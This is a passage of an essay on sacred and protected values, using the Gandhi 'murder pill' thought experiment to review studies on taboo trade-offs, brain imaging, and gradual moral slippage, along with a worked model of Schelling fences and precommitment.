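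The auction removes one instrumental reason for refusing. Nobody would have died if a participant had signed a statement that he was willing to kill, so concern for victims can't easily explain why participants refused. A general dislike of lying doesn't explain it well either, because many of the same people were ready to sign false statements about soft drinks. Embarrassment is harder to rule out, but the researchers could have tested for it by promising some participants that the signed page would be shredded immediately.

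However, signing for money would not have made a participant want to kill. One who refused may have been protecting his honesty about killing, or his opinion of himself, which Bénabou and Tirole's model would predict. The study therefore suggests that some people care about more than the consequences of disowning a value, but it doesn't test Gandhi's wish not to want to kill.

### Looking for a rule in the brain

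Berns and colleagues used functional magnetic resonance imaging, which tracks brain activity through changes in the blood, to test whether people treat a sacred value as a rule or as something with a very large weight. They focused on the first stage, when participants were only reading and didn't yet know they could sell anything.

They first looked for brain regions that were more active when people chose between statements on grounds of right and wrong than when they weighed costs and benefits. They found one, the left temporoparietal junction, towards the back of the brain. It was also more active when people read statements from the pairs they later refused to sell. Two parietal regions that were more active in cost-benefit choices responded more to the pairs that people later priced.

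The left ventrolateral prefrontal cortex, which earlier studies had linked to retrieving rules from memory, also responded more to the refused pairs. The difference remained when the researchers excluded statements about illegal acts, so participants weren't simply remembering the law. Berns and colleagues conclude that people retrieve sacred values as moral rules and don't calculate their utility.

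Each brain region takes part in many mental processes, so activity in a region doesn't show which process is occurring. *Prestige, Pride, and Belief* (Niazi, 2026), a review of research on status and belief, applies this caution to all the imaging evidence it covers, including the auction study. Berns and colleagues partly avoided the problem by relying on participants' own accounts of how they had chosen. But participants gave those accounts months later, and people can be wrong about their own reasons.

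Even if the participants were retrieving rules, we can't learn from the scans why they held those rules. A driver stops at a red light without calculating anything, but he follows the rule because it prevents crashes. Similarly, a pacifist might have worked out long ago that killing is never worth it, and now remember only the conclusion. He would be following a rule, but one he adopted for instrumental reasons.

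A later study gives the imaging result only partial support. In *Neuroimaging 'will to fight' for sacred values*, Hamid, Pretus and colleagues (2019) scanned 30 men in Barcelona who supported Lashkar-et-Taiba, the militant group that carried out the 2008 Mumbai attacks. Each man rated how willing he was to fight and die for six sacred values, which he would not give up for any material incentive, and for six other values. The sacred values produced less activity than the others in several brain regions that earlier work had linked to calculating costs and consequences.

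One of these regions was in the parietal cortex, which fits the auction study. Another was the inferior frontal gyrus, which overlaps with the ventrolateral prefrontal cortex, but the auction study found that area *more* active for sacred values. The two results needn't conflict, because rating one's readiness to die is very different from reading a sentence in silence. But they make it doubtful that sacred values have a single pattern of brain activity.

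The Barcelona study also shows why refusals can't establish that a value is good in itself. On average, the men rated their willingness to fight and die for their sacred values at 6.59 out of 7. If refusing to sell a value showed that it had worth, a militant's refusal to give up armed struggle for any sum would count as much as a pacifist's refusal to give up peace.

### Exceptions people allow when asked

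Researchers can ask people whether they really mean "never" rather than offer them money. Baron and Leshner interviewed 50 students about 13 actions, including cutting down all the trees in an old-growth forest and dumping a factory's rubbish in a river. For each action, the students said whether great enough benefits could make it acceptable or whether no benefits could. They chose "never" 57 per cent of the time on average. The figure was 90 per cent for dumping rubbish and 28 per cent for eating tuna when tuna boats kill many dolphins.

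The interviewer then asked the students to think of benefits that would make the forbidden actions acceptable. They could do so for 53 per cent of these answers, but they changed only 10 per cent. Baron and Leshner conclude from this and six further experiments that protected values are open to challenge, though this challenge usually failed. A student may have imagined a forest whose destruction would cure malaria and still thought the case too far-fetched to affect her answer.

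In the second experiment, 50 people completed an online questionnaire and could tick several responses to each action. In 38 per cent of cases, they said they could imagine no situation in which the action was acceptable. They accepted it to save a human life in 30 per cent of cases and for economic benefits in 11 per cent. Many of them would therefore break a rule to save a life but not to make money, which is consistent with Katsafanas's first condition for a sacred value.

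People also sometimes endorse a general principle more readily than its applications. Baron and Leshner cite an American survey in which 89 per cent of respondents believed in free speech for everyone, whatever their views, but only 29 per cent thought that groups such as the Nazis and the Ku Klux Klan should be allowed to put their views on public television. Baron and Leshner note that these answers may be consistent, because a person can believe in free speech without thinking that it includes a right to airtime. They therefore had the students supply their own exceptions.

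Baron and Leshner found that people were less likely to call a value absolute when the violation was smaller or less probable, even though people say that the amount of harm makes no difference to their protected values. Someone who gave a value absolute priority would not make these exceptions. Baron and Leshner suggest that people who call a value absolute have in mind a violation of a certain size and probability. Similarly, a pacifist like Gandhi who says he would never risk wanting to kill may be thinking of the pill, and have no view about slightly suspicious drinking water.

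None of this shows that a protected value is instrumental, since a woman who would let a forest be cut down to cure malaria may still want it preserved for its own sake.

People can also follow a rule without exception for instrumental reasons. Baron and Leshner describe an argument, made by utilitarian philosophers since Mill, that following a rule every time may do the most good if justified exceptions are rare and people are bad at recognising them. Political terrorists usually believe that their case is an exception, and in hindsight almost none of them have been right. A pacifist who distrusts his judgement could refuse every offer of the pill on these grounds without minding the desire to kill at all.

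### Objecting to taking part

In *Protected Values*, Baron and Spranca (1997) propose that protected values come from moral rules about actions. On their account, people care about their own participation in a transaction as well as its consequences. For example, people with a protected value for forests say they should not buy shares in a company that destroys them, even if the purchase would affect neither the share price nor anyone else's behaviour.

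The objection to buying the shares comes closer than the auction to meeting the test for wanting something for its own sake. The same trees will fall whoever buys the shares, so the objection isn't a means of saving trees. But it corresponds to Gandhi's wish not to kill rather than to his wish not to want to kill, because an investor who longs to make money from logging still keeps the rule if he never buys a share.

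If protected values are rules about acting, their holders should mind doing harm more than allowing it. *Protected values and omission bias* (Ritov and Baron, 1999) reports this pattern in three experiments. *Omission bias* is a preference for harm caused by inaction over equal or smaller harm caused by action. Someone with the bias might refuse to cut down one forest even to save several others. A Gandhi who refuses to kill two people when 200 will otherwise die makes a similar choice.

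Other researchers found the opposite. In *Protected Values: No Omission Bias and No Framing Effects*, people with protected values tended to prefer acting when given environmental scenarios. They were more likely to feel obliged to do something than forbidden to do it. *Protected Values and Omission Bias as Deontological Judgments*, a later review, again reports a link with omission bias. It argues that protected values requiring action are relatively rare because they could create infinite obligations. For example, a pacifist who had to prevent every killing, rather than just never kill, would always have more to do.

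The disagreement matters if a donor offers to save 200 people on the condition that Gandhi takes the pill. If his sacred value is a ban on joining in violence, it requires him to refuse, but if it is a duty to protect people from violence, it may require him to accept. So when a man says that non-violence is not for sale, we can't predict how he would respond to such an offer until we know which of these he means.

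### Anger at people who think it over

A flat refusal can also be the safest answer. Tetlock and colleagues call an exchange of a sacred value for money a *taboo trade-off*. A choice between two sacred values, such as one life and another, is a *tragic trade-off*, and an ordinary purchase is a *routine* one.

In their first experiment, they asked 127 students from campus political groups how they felt about routine transactions, such as paying a cleaner, and taboo ones, such as buying votes, body organs or the right to adopt an orphan. The taboo transactions produced much more outrage, averaging 4.48 on a seven-point scale against 2.68 for the routine ones. Libertarians were hardly annoyed by the taboo transactions, while Marxists were more offended than the other groups even by routine purchases. Outrage therefore depends on a person's politics, which is a further reason not to treat it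 as a guide to what has worth.

Thinking about the taboo transactions also seemed to make people want to reaffirm their values. Liberals and conservatives were keener to campaign against the sale of adoption rights if they were asked just after reading the list of transactions than if they were asked before. They may have felt tainted by the list, but Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge that they may also have come away thinking such sales were a real threat.

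The second experiment had 228 participants, who read about a hospital administrator named Robert. In one version, he could pay $1 million for a liver transplant to save a five-year-old called Johnny, or spend the money on things like equipment and salaries. In the other, he had one liver and had to choose between Johnny and another child. Some participants read that he decided quickly, and others that he thought about it for a long time. Their average outrage, from 1 to 7, was as follows:

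| What Robert does | Johnny or $1 million | Johnny or another child |
|---|---|---|
| Saves Johnny quickly | 1.51 | 4.43 |
| Saves Johnny after long thought | 3.43 | 3.05 |
| Chooses the alternative quickly | 5.14 | 4.31 |
| Chooses the alternative after long thought | 5.71 | 3.33 |

People thought less of Robert for hesitating when the alternative was money, even if he saved Johnny in the end, but they thought better of him for taking his time when the alternative was another child's life.

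Anyone who expects this reaction has a reason to refuse the murder pill at once and in public, whatever he would do in private. A pacifist who asked for a week to consider a cash offer might lose his followers even if he then turned it down. We should therefore be more cautious about public refusals. The experiment measured only how people reacted to a story, and nobody had to punish a real administrator or give up any money.

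Refusing also saves effort. The MIT Press Reader's *Why Sacred Values Are Dangerous* points out that people who don't drink never have to ask themselves whether they have had enough. A sacred value lets them skip weighing the options and feel they are doing the right thing. Hanselmann and Tanner, in *Taboos and conflicts in decision making*, argue that such values can therefore make a decision easier. In their two experiments, the difficulty of a decision and the negative emotion it caused followed different patterns, so a choice can be distressing without being hard. A man's quick, upset refusal of the pill fits deep conviction, but it also fits relief at not having to think about it.

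Some people will pay to avoid this kind of thinking. McGraw, Davis and colleagues, in *The price of not putting a price on love*, studied how people buy things for weddings and funerals. Buyers chose expensive items over equally appealing cheaper ones, looked less for lower prices and were less willing to negotiate. Their reluctance therefore affected what they did, and it cost them money. Yet a man who won't haggle over an engagement ring still buys one he can afford, so he limits what he spends on love while avoiding the thought that he is doing so.

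### Changing the description

Tetlock (2003), in *Thinking the unthinkable*, reports that people who refuse a taboo trade-off often go along with it when someone redescribes it as routine or tragic. For example, Robert could say he was choosing between Johnny and the patients the new equipment would save, rather than between Johnny and $1 million.

This needn't show that people's objections are shallow, because the new description may contain new information. If people hadn't been told that the equipment would save lives, it is reasonable for them to reconsider when they learn this. The objection looks shallow only if they already knew all the facts and changed their minds because of the wording.

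We could check this by making Gandhi the same offer in two ways. In the first, a donor offers him $1 million to take the pill, and Gandhi knows he would spend it all on protecting 200 villagers from a massacre. In the second, the donor offers to protect the same villagers himself if Gandhi takes the pill. If Gandhi refuses the first offer and accepts the second, he objects to selling his peaceful will more than to losing it. Raz's argument about friendship might justify the distinction, but Gandhi could no longer say he would never give up his peaceful will.

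Not all rewording has this effect. In the environmental study that found no omission bias, people with strong protected values gave the same answers whether the outcomes were described positively or negatively, while people with few such values were easily swayed. Tetlock's rewordings instead change which values seem to be in competition, so a committed pacifist might respond to them even if positive or negative descriptions made no difference.

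Researchers can also keep the description the same but remove the reasons people give for objecting. *Tetlock and Taboo*, a blog post, describes a survey in which researchers asked opponents of markets in organs and adoption rights to suppose that the poor had vouchers, that everyone had a high guaranteed income, or that every other method had failed. Sixty per cent still opposed the markets, so worry about exploiting the poor doesn't seem to be their whole objection. But they may have had other practical worries, such as sellers lying about their health, so the survey doesn't show that they opposed the markets for no further reason.

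### Using a value for gain

Praise for a sacred value's usefulness may threaten it more than offers of money do. *Instrumental Use Erodes Sacred Values* (Ruttan and Nordgren, 2021) reports seven studies, with 2,785 participants in total, of what happens when people see someone use such a value out of self-interest. In a blog post about the research, Ruttan (2021) mentions the popular "business case" for social values, the argument that supporting diversity or sustainability will be profitable for companies.

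In the first six studies, people who had seen a value used in this way considered it less sacred afterwards. In the third and fourth, they were also less willing to donate to causes connected with it. In the seventh, they were less resistant to trading it off. Samples of this size can reveal fairly small effects, so the agreement between the studies is better evidence of the direction of the change than of its size.

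Ruttan and Nordgren offer two explanations. Seeing a value used for profit may change people's idea of how others normally treat it. Using a value for profit also provokes less outrage than an open taboo trade-off, so people don't feel the need to defend the value. Gandhi would probably become more committed to non-violence if a stranger offered him $1 million to renounce it. But he might not object if a clothing company used non-violence to sell shirts, and after enough advertisements he might revere it less.

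This is roughly the reverse of Mill's account of money, in which people come to want a means for its own sake. But Ruttan and Nordgren measured how sacred people held a value and what they would do or trade for it, not whether they wanted it only as a means. A person who comes to think that peace can be traded for other things may still want peace when there is nothing to gain from it.

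## Deciding about a series of small changes

In *Schelling fences on slippery slopes*, Scott Alexander replaces the murder pill with a hundred weaker ones. Gandhi gets $1 million for each pill he takes, and each lowers his reluctance to murder by 1 per cent of its original strength. The first pill looks like a good deal, because a man with 99 per cent of Gandhi's reluctance is still very unlikely to hurt anyone, and he could give the money to a charity that saves lives.

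Suppose Gandhi thinks it over and decides he can safely go down to 95 per cent, but no further. Once he gets there, the man deciding whether to take the sixth pill cares slightly less about pacifism than the original Gandhi did. He doesn't want to become a murderer either, but 90 per cent seems safe enough to him. At 90 per cent he thinks the same about 85, and eventually he is killing people in the streets of Delhi.

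### The slide in numbers

Suppose each point of reluctance that Gandhi sells brings 10 units of good, and selling *x* points costs him *x*² units. (The units are only illustrations.) The cost grows faster than the number of pills because a man who has lost ten points may be far more than twice as dangerous as one who has lost five. The total value of selling *x* points is then

10*x* − *x*²

One pill is worth 10 − 1 = 9, two are worth 20 − 4 = 16, and five are worth 50 − 25 = 25. A sixth would add 10 to the gain but 11 to the loss, so Gandhi prefers to stop at five.

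The man at 95 per cent uses the same formula but measures *x* from his own level, so he counts the sixth pill as his first. It gains him 10 and loses him 1. He too prefers to sell five points and stop, as does the man at 90. If nothing interrupts them, twenty successive selves each sell five points.

| Where the slide ends | Total of what each self thinks he gained | Value by the original Gandhi's measure |
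|---|---|---|
| 95 per cent | 25 | 25 |
| 90 per cent | 50 | 0 |
| 80 per cent | 100 | −200 |
| 50 per cent | 250 | −2,000 |
| 0 per cent | 500 | −9,000 |

Each of the twenty deals is good by the values Gandhi holds when he makes it, but the original Gandhi would score taking all hundred pills at 1,000 − 10,000 = −9,000.

A weaker conscience isn't enough to produce this slide. Suppose the man at 95 per cent still measures his loss from 100, as Gandhi did, but cares only 95 per cent as much about it. He then counts the loss from the sixth pill as 0.95 × 11 = 10.45, which is more than the 10 it brings in, so he stops where Gandhi wanted him to. He keeps taking pills only if he treats 95 per cent as normal and disregards how far he has already come.

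### Refusing the first pill or committing to stop

Gandhi can avoid the slide by refusing the first pill, for a score of 0. But Alexander finds it odd to turn down a million dollars to avoid becoming a man who would behave almost exactly as Gandhi does now.

Gandhi's alternative is to take five pills and make sure he stops there. Alexander suggests that Gandhi could swear an oath, or give his most valuable possessions to a friend with instructions to destroy them if he takes a sixth pill. The threat has to work on Gandhi after five pills, when he expects to gain 25 by selling five more points, so the possessions must be worth more than 25 to him at that time. His letters about non-violence might not be, because their value to him may have fallen along with his pacifism. It would be safer to deal with a seller who has only five pills.

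Alexander calls this kind of stopping point a Schelling fence, after the economist Thomas Schelling. In *Ethics, Law, and Self-Command*, Schelling describes people who know their preferences will be different when the time comes to act, and who would choose differently if they could decide in advance. His examples include spending binges and stage fright. In these cases the preferences change when the occasion arrives, whereas Gandhi's change because he has carried out the first part of his plan.

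Alexander's everyday example is a computer game that he means to stop playing at midnight. At midnight he wants ten more minutes, and at ten past he wants another ten. If he has settled on midnight beforehand, he can tell himself that the alternative to stopping now is playing until dawn. Midnight works partly because it is a round number, and someone who doesn't consider stopping until 12:01 will find it harder to choose a time he can keep to. By that standard, 95 per cent is not a very good fence, because taking no pills at all is a much more obvious place to stop.

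If the commitment holds with probability *p*, and its failure leads to the whole slide, the plan is worth 25*p* − 9,000(1 − *p*). This is better than refusing only if *p* is above 9,000/9,025, or about 99.7 per cent. A 99 per cent reliable oath isn't good enough:

(0.99 × 25) − (0.01 × 9,000) = −65.25

But a broken oath need not lead all the way to the bottom. The reliability that Gandhi needs depends on where he would end up:

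| If the commitment fails, he ends at | The commitment must hold with a probability above |
|---|---|
| 90 per cent | 0 |
| 80 per cent | 88.9 per cent |
| 50 per cent | 98.8 per cent |
| 0 per cent | 99.7 per cent |

### Choosing the whole series at once

Someone might reply that Gandhi should never have considered the first pill on its own. If he can foresee that each later self will make the same kind of bargain, then taking the first pill means choosing the whole series, which is worth −9,000, so he should refuse. This reply doesn't need a special theory of choice, because taking the first pill helps cause everything that follows, and the realistic agents that Everitt and colleagues described already take such effects into account.

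But later selves may have the same foresight, which would make the slide much shorter. We can see why by starting with a man who has nine points left. He will sell them all, because that brings in 90 and costs 81. A man with ten points left knows this, so for him taking one more pill means taking ten, which would bring in 100 and cost 100. If he refuses deals that only break even, he stops. Men with 11 to 19 points left will therefore go down to ten and no further, and a man with 20 will stop where he is. The pattern repeats all the way up, so the man at 95 per cent would stop at 90.

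The original Gandhi would also expect to end at 90 and break even, so he would refuse the first pill. Foresight lets him avoid the disaster, but he still needs a commitment to gain the 25. Even an unreliable commitment is now worth making, because the worst result is a score of 0. He slides all the way only if each successive self wrongly expects the next one to keep to his plan.

A series of defensible choices can turn out badly even if nobody's values change. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* traces some of these cases to options that a person can't rank. Suppose a woman can't say whether a career in music is better or worse than one in law. She might leave a well-paid music job for a law firm, and later leave the firm for a badly paid music job. She can defend each move, but she ends up with a worse job than she started with. She too would have done better to consider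 the moves together.

### Binding a man who will disagree

If Gandhi's commitment works, it will stop him from doing what he wants once he reaches 95 per cent. The philosopher Brock objects to such arrangements as a "tyranny of the present". *The ethics of anti-love drugs qua precommitment strategy*, a paper about drugs that would help people fall out of love, explains his argument that autonomy includes being able to revise one's idea of a good life and act on the revision. On this view, nobody should take that ability away from his later self unless something is wrong with the later self's decision-making. The paper itself concludes that no objection to such commitments is decisive.

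*Consent in flux* considers a volunteer who receives a brain implant after agreeing that doctors may later remove it. After living with it, she wants to keep it. The paper argues that her earlier agreement shouldn't automatically override her wishes if she is still competent to decide, because a change in preferences doesn't by itself show that she has become less autonomous.

The man at 95 per cent is probably competent too, but his complaint is weaker than the volunteer's, because keeping the implant mainly affects her, while Gandhi's reluctance to murder protects other people. He also can't object in principle to binding later selves, since, as Alexander notes, he is eager to make the man at 90 per cent stop there.

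Gandhi should also consider whether the man who disagrees with him might be right. Douglas (2010), in *Intertemporal Disagreement and Empirical Slippery Slope Arguments*, examines arguments that we shouldn't do something mild because it will lead us to do something extreme. Their defenders predict that people who have done the mild thing will choose the extreme one. Douglas argues that this prediction is itself some evidence that the extreme thing is acceptable:

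1. If those people choose the extreme thing, they may well sincerely believe that they should.
2. They will have experience of the mild thing, which we lack, so they may be better judges than we are.
3. If they are right because the extreme thing is good, we have some reason to help bring it about.

Douglas doesn't claim that this evidence is always strong. It barely weakens a premise that is already very well supported, such as the premise that we shouldn't bring about involuntary euthanasia. The last step also fails if what people should do depends only on the aims they have at the time. The argument fails too if the mild act corrupts the people who do it. For example, someone who avoids a first packet of cigarettes for fear of becoming a regular smoker needn't treat the choices they would make as a smoker as wise, because addiction would explain them.

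The 1 per cent pill is a corrupting influence of this kind, so the later man's greater comfort with murder is no evidence that murder is acceptable. But if he has spent a year at 95 per cent without a single violent impulse, he knows more than Gandhi did about how dangerous that level is. Gandhi could reasonably allow him to report this to a friend who has taken no pills and let the friend decide whether he takes a sixth.

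### When he minds the alteration itself

The term *x*² covers only the consequences Gandhi expects from a weaker reluctance to kill. He may also object for its own sake to becoming more willing to kill, much as *w* measured his objection to wanting to kill. Suppose this objection has the same weight for any alteration, however small.

If the fixed cost is 30, the best plan, taking five pills, is worth 25 − 30 = −5, so he refuses the first pill even if he is certain to stop at 95. If the fixed cost is 20, the same plan is worth +5, and he accepts if he can rely on himself to stop. His commitment to stopping must be even more reliable than before, because he has less to gain. If failing to stop means sliding all the way, the commitment must hold with a probability above 9,020/9,025, or about 99.94 per cent.

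Another pacifist may mind losing each point equally, including the first. If he counts each lost point as a loss of 6, in addition to its effects, he will take two pills and stop. He will refuse the first pill only if he counts each lost point as a loss of at least 9.

Suppose a man has an objection to becoming less reluctant to kill that stays the same however small the change. We can find out what he is protecting by offering him a pill that would make him 1 per cent *more* reluctant. If he refuses, he wants to keep his conscience free from tampering in either direction. If he accepts, he objects only to becoming more willing to kill.

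The pills may weaken this concern too. Suppose someone secretly puts them in Gandhi's food, and each removes 1 per cent of the original fixed cost of 30. After 16 pills, the fixed cost is 25.2, which is more than the 25 he could gain by selling five points, so he refuses to sell any. After 17, it is 24.9, and he begins to sell. A man whose fixed cost starts at 20 has no such protection, because he and all his successors will find the next five pills worth taking.

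Gandhi shouldn't raise the cost from 20 to 30 out of fear of the slide, because his calculation already includes it.

### Experiments with gradual temptation

The slide depends on whether people really judge each step from where they now stand. Welsh, Ordóñez and colleagues (2015), in *The slippery slope*, tested a related idea in four studies, each with several rounds. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Slippery-Slope Effect* describes one in which 73 students solved maths problems, marked their own work and took their pay from an envelope. Codes on the papers allowed the researchers to detect cheating afterwards. The pay for each correct answer depended on the group:

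| Group | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | $2.50 | $2.50 | $2.50 |
| Abrupt | Nothing | Nothing | $2.50 |
| Gradual | $0.25 | $1.00 | $2.50 |

The gradual group cheated at twice the rate of the others. In the last round every group had the same incentive, so the difference probably came from the earlier rounds. But each group had only about 24 students, so the true effect could be much larger or smaller than a doubling. UNC Kenan-Flagler's *The slippery slope is all downhill*, an account from the business school of one of the researchers, adds that the four studies used three different tasks, so the result is less likely to depend on self-marked maths.

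Welsh and colleagues attribute the effect to *moral disengagement*, the psychologist Albert Bandura's term for the ways people excuse their own misconduct. Reeck and Ariely (2025) explain in *Dishonest behavior can transition to continuous ethical transgressions* that the team tested this by asking participants, just before the last opportunity to cheat, how far they excused such behaviour. Those who had faced gradual changes in pay made more excuses. Cheating fell when participants first wrote down an outcome they strongly wanted to avoid and how they planned to avoid it. Gandhi could do something similar by picturing the streets of Delhi before taking each pill.

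In a pilot experiment, Reeck and Ariely asked 36 students which side of a box had more dots. They paid 5 cents for answering "right" and half a cent for answering "left", whether or not the answer was correct. Within 100 trials, 19 of the students had begun to give the better-paid answer every time, starting on average at about the 41st trial. After that they answered faster, as if they had stopped considering the question. But they may just have learned that nobody penalised false answers, and the other 17 students never settled into constant cheating.

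*Moral Rationalization Contributes More Strongly to Escalation of Unethical Behavior* also suggests that unethical behavior often does not escalate. In one of its experiments, participants could deceive another player in two rounds. Everyone who was honest in the first round was also honest in the second. Of the 85 per cent who lied in the first round, 68 per cent sent the same message again rather than a worse or milder lie.

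Bribery seems to follow the opposite pattern from the cheating Welsh studied. *The Road to Bribery and Corruption* reports four experiments in which people were more likely to commit severe corruption if they could do so immediately than if they had first committed minor corruption. PsyPost's *When ‘golden opportunity’ to bribe arises, it’s hard to pass up* (2017) describes the finding as a steep cliff instead of a slippery slope.

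The difference could arise because every corrupt act brings a fixed amount of guilt, whatever its size. A person who works up to a large bribe in two steps would then feel that guilt twice, while one who goes straight to it would feel it once, so dividing the wrong into smaller parts would make it less attractive. If guilt instead rises steeply with the size of each act, as in the formula for the pills, dividing the wrong makes it more attractive. A little cheating on a maths test may be easier to excuse than a small bribe to an official.

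These experiments changed what people could gain by behaving badly, but didn't give anyone a new desire. A student who inflates his score in the third round may value honesty as much as before and have found an excuse to cheat this time. The cheating studies therefore give some support to the idea that people get used to small steps, but they don't show that anyone would come to value honesty less, the way Gandhi comes to value pacifism less.

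### Small steps for good reasons

Alexander's own condition for a real slippery slope is that a change also affects people's willingness or ability to oppose later changes. The pills meet this condition, but so does a good education. *Living on a Slippery Slope* (2005) points out that our actions always shape the people we become, sometimes for the better, so we can't simply avoid slippery slopes.

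Suppose a historian shows Gandhi one new case every year in which armed police prevented a massacre. Gandhi checks each case, and after twenty years he believes it is sometimes permissible for police to shoot. If the young Gandhi had known his view would change, he might have sworn never to look at the cases. That oath would have been a mistake, because his later view is based on what he learned from them.

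Douglas gives a historical example of the same mistake. Before the abolition of slavery, an American preacher warned that freeing black people might lead to black governors, legislators and judges. His prediction was correct, and the people who later extended those freedoms were right to do so. He should have asked whether those people might have good reasons for taking the steps he feared.

It can be hard to tell whether someone has learned something or only got used to it. A surgeon's horror at cutting into a living body fades with practice, but so does a soldier's horror at killing, and the fading doesn't show that either act is right. The surgeon can point to patients who recovered, and helping them recover would have been a good reason to operate even before her horror faded.

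Gandhi can apply the same test to any gradual change he foresees by asking what his later self could say to persuade him now, before the change has affected his judgement. A later self who had spent twenty years in the archive could show him the records. A later self at 95 per cent might be able to show that he had hurt nobody, but he would have no argument for caring less if he did hurt someone.
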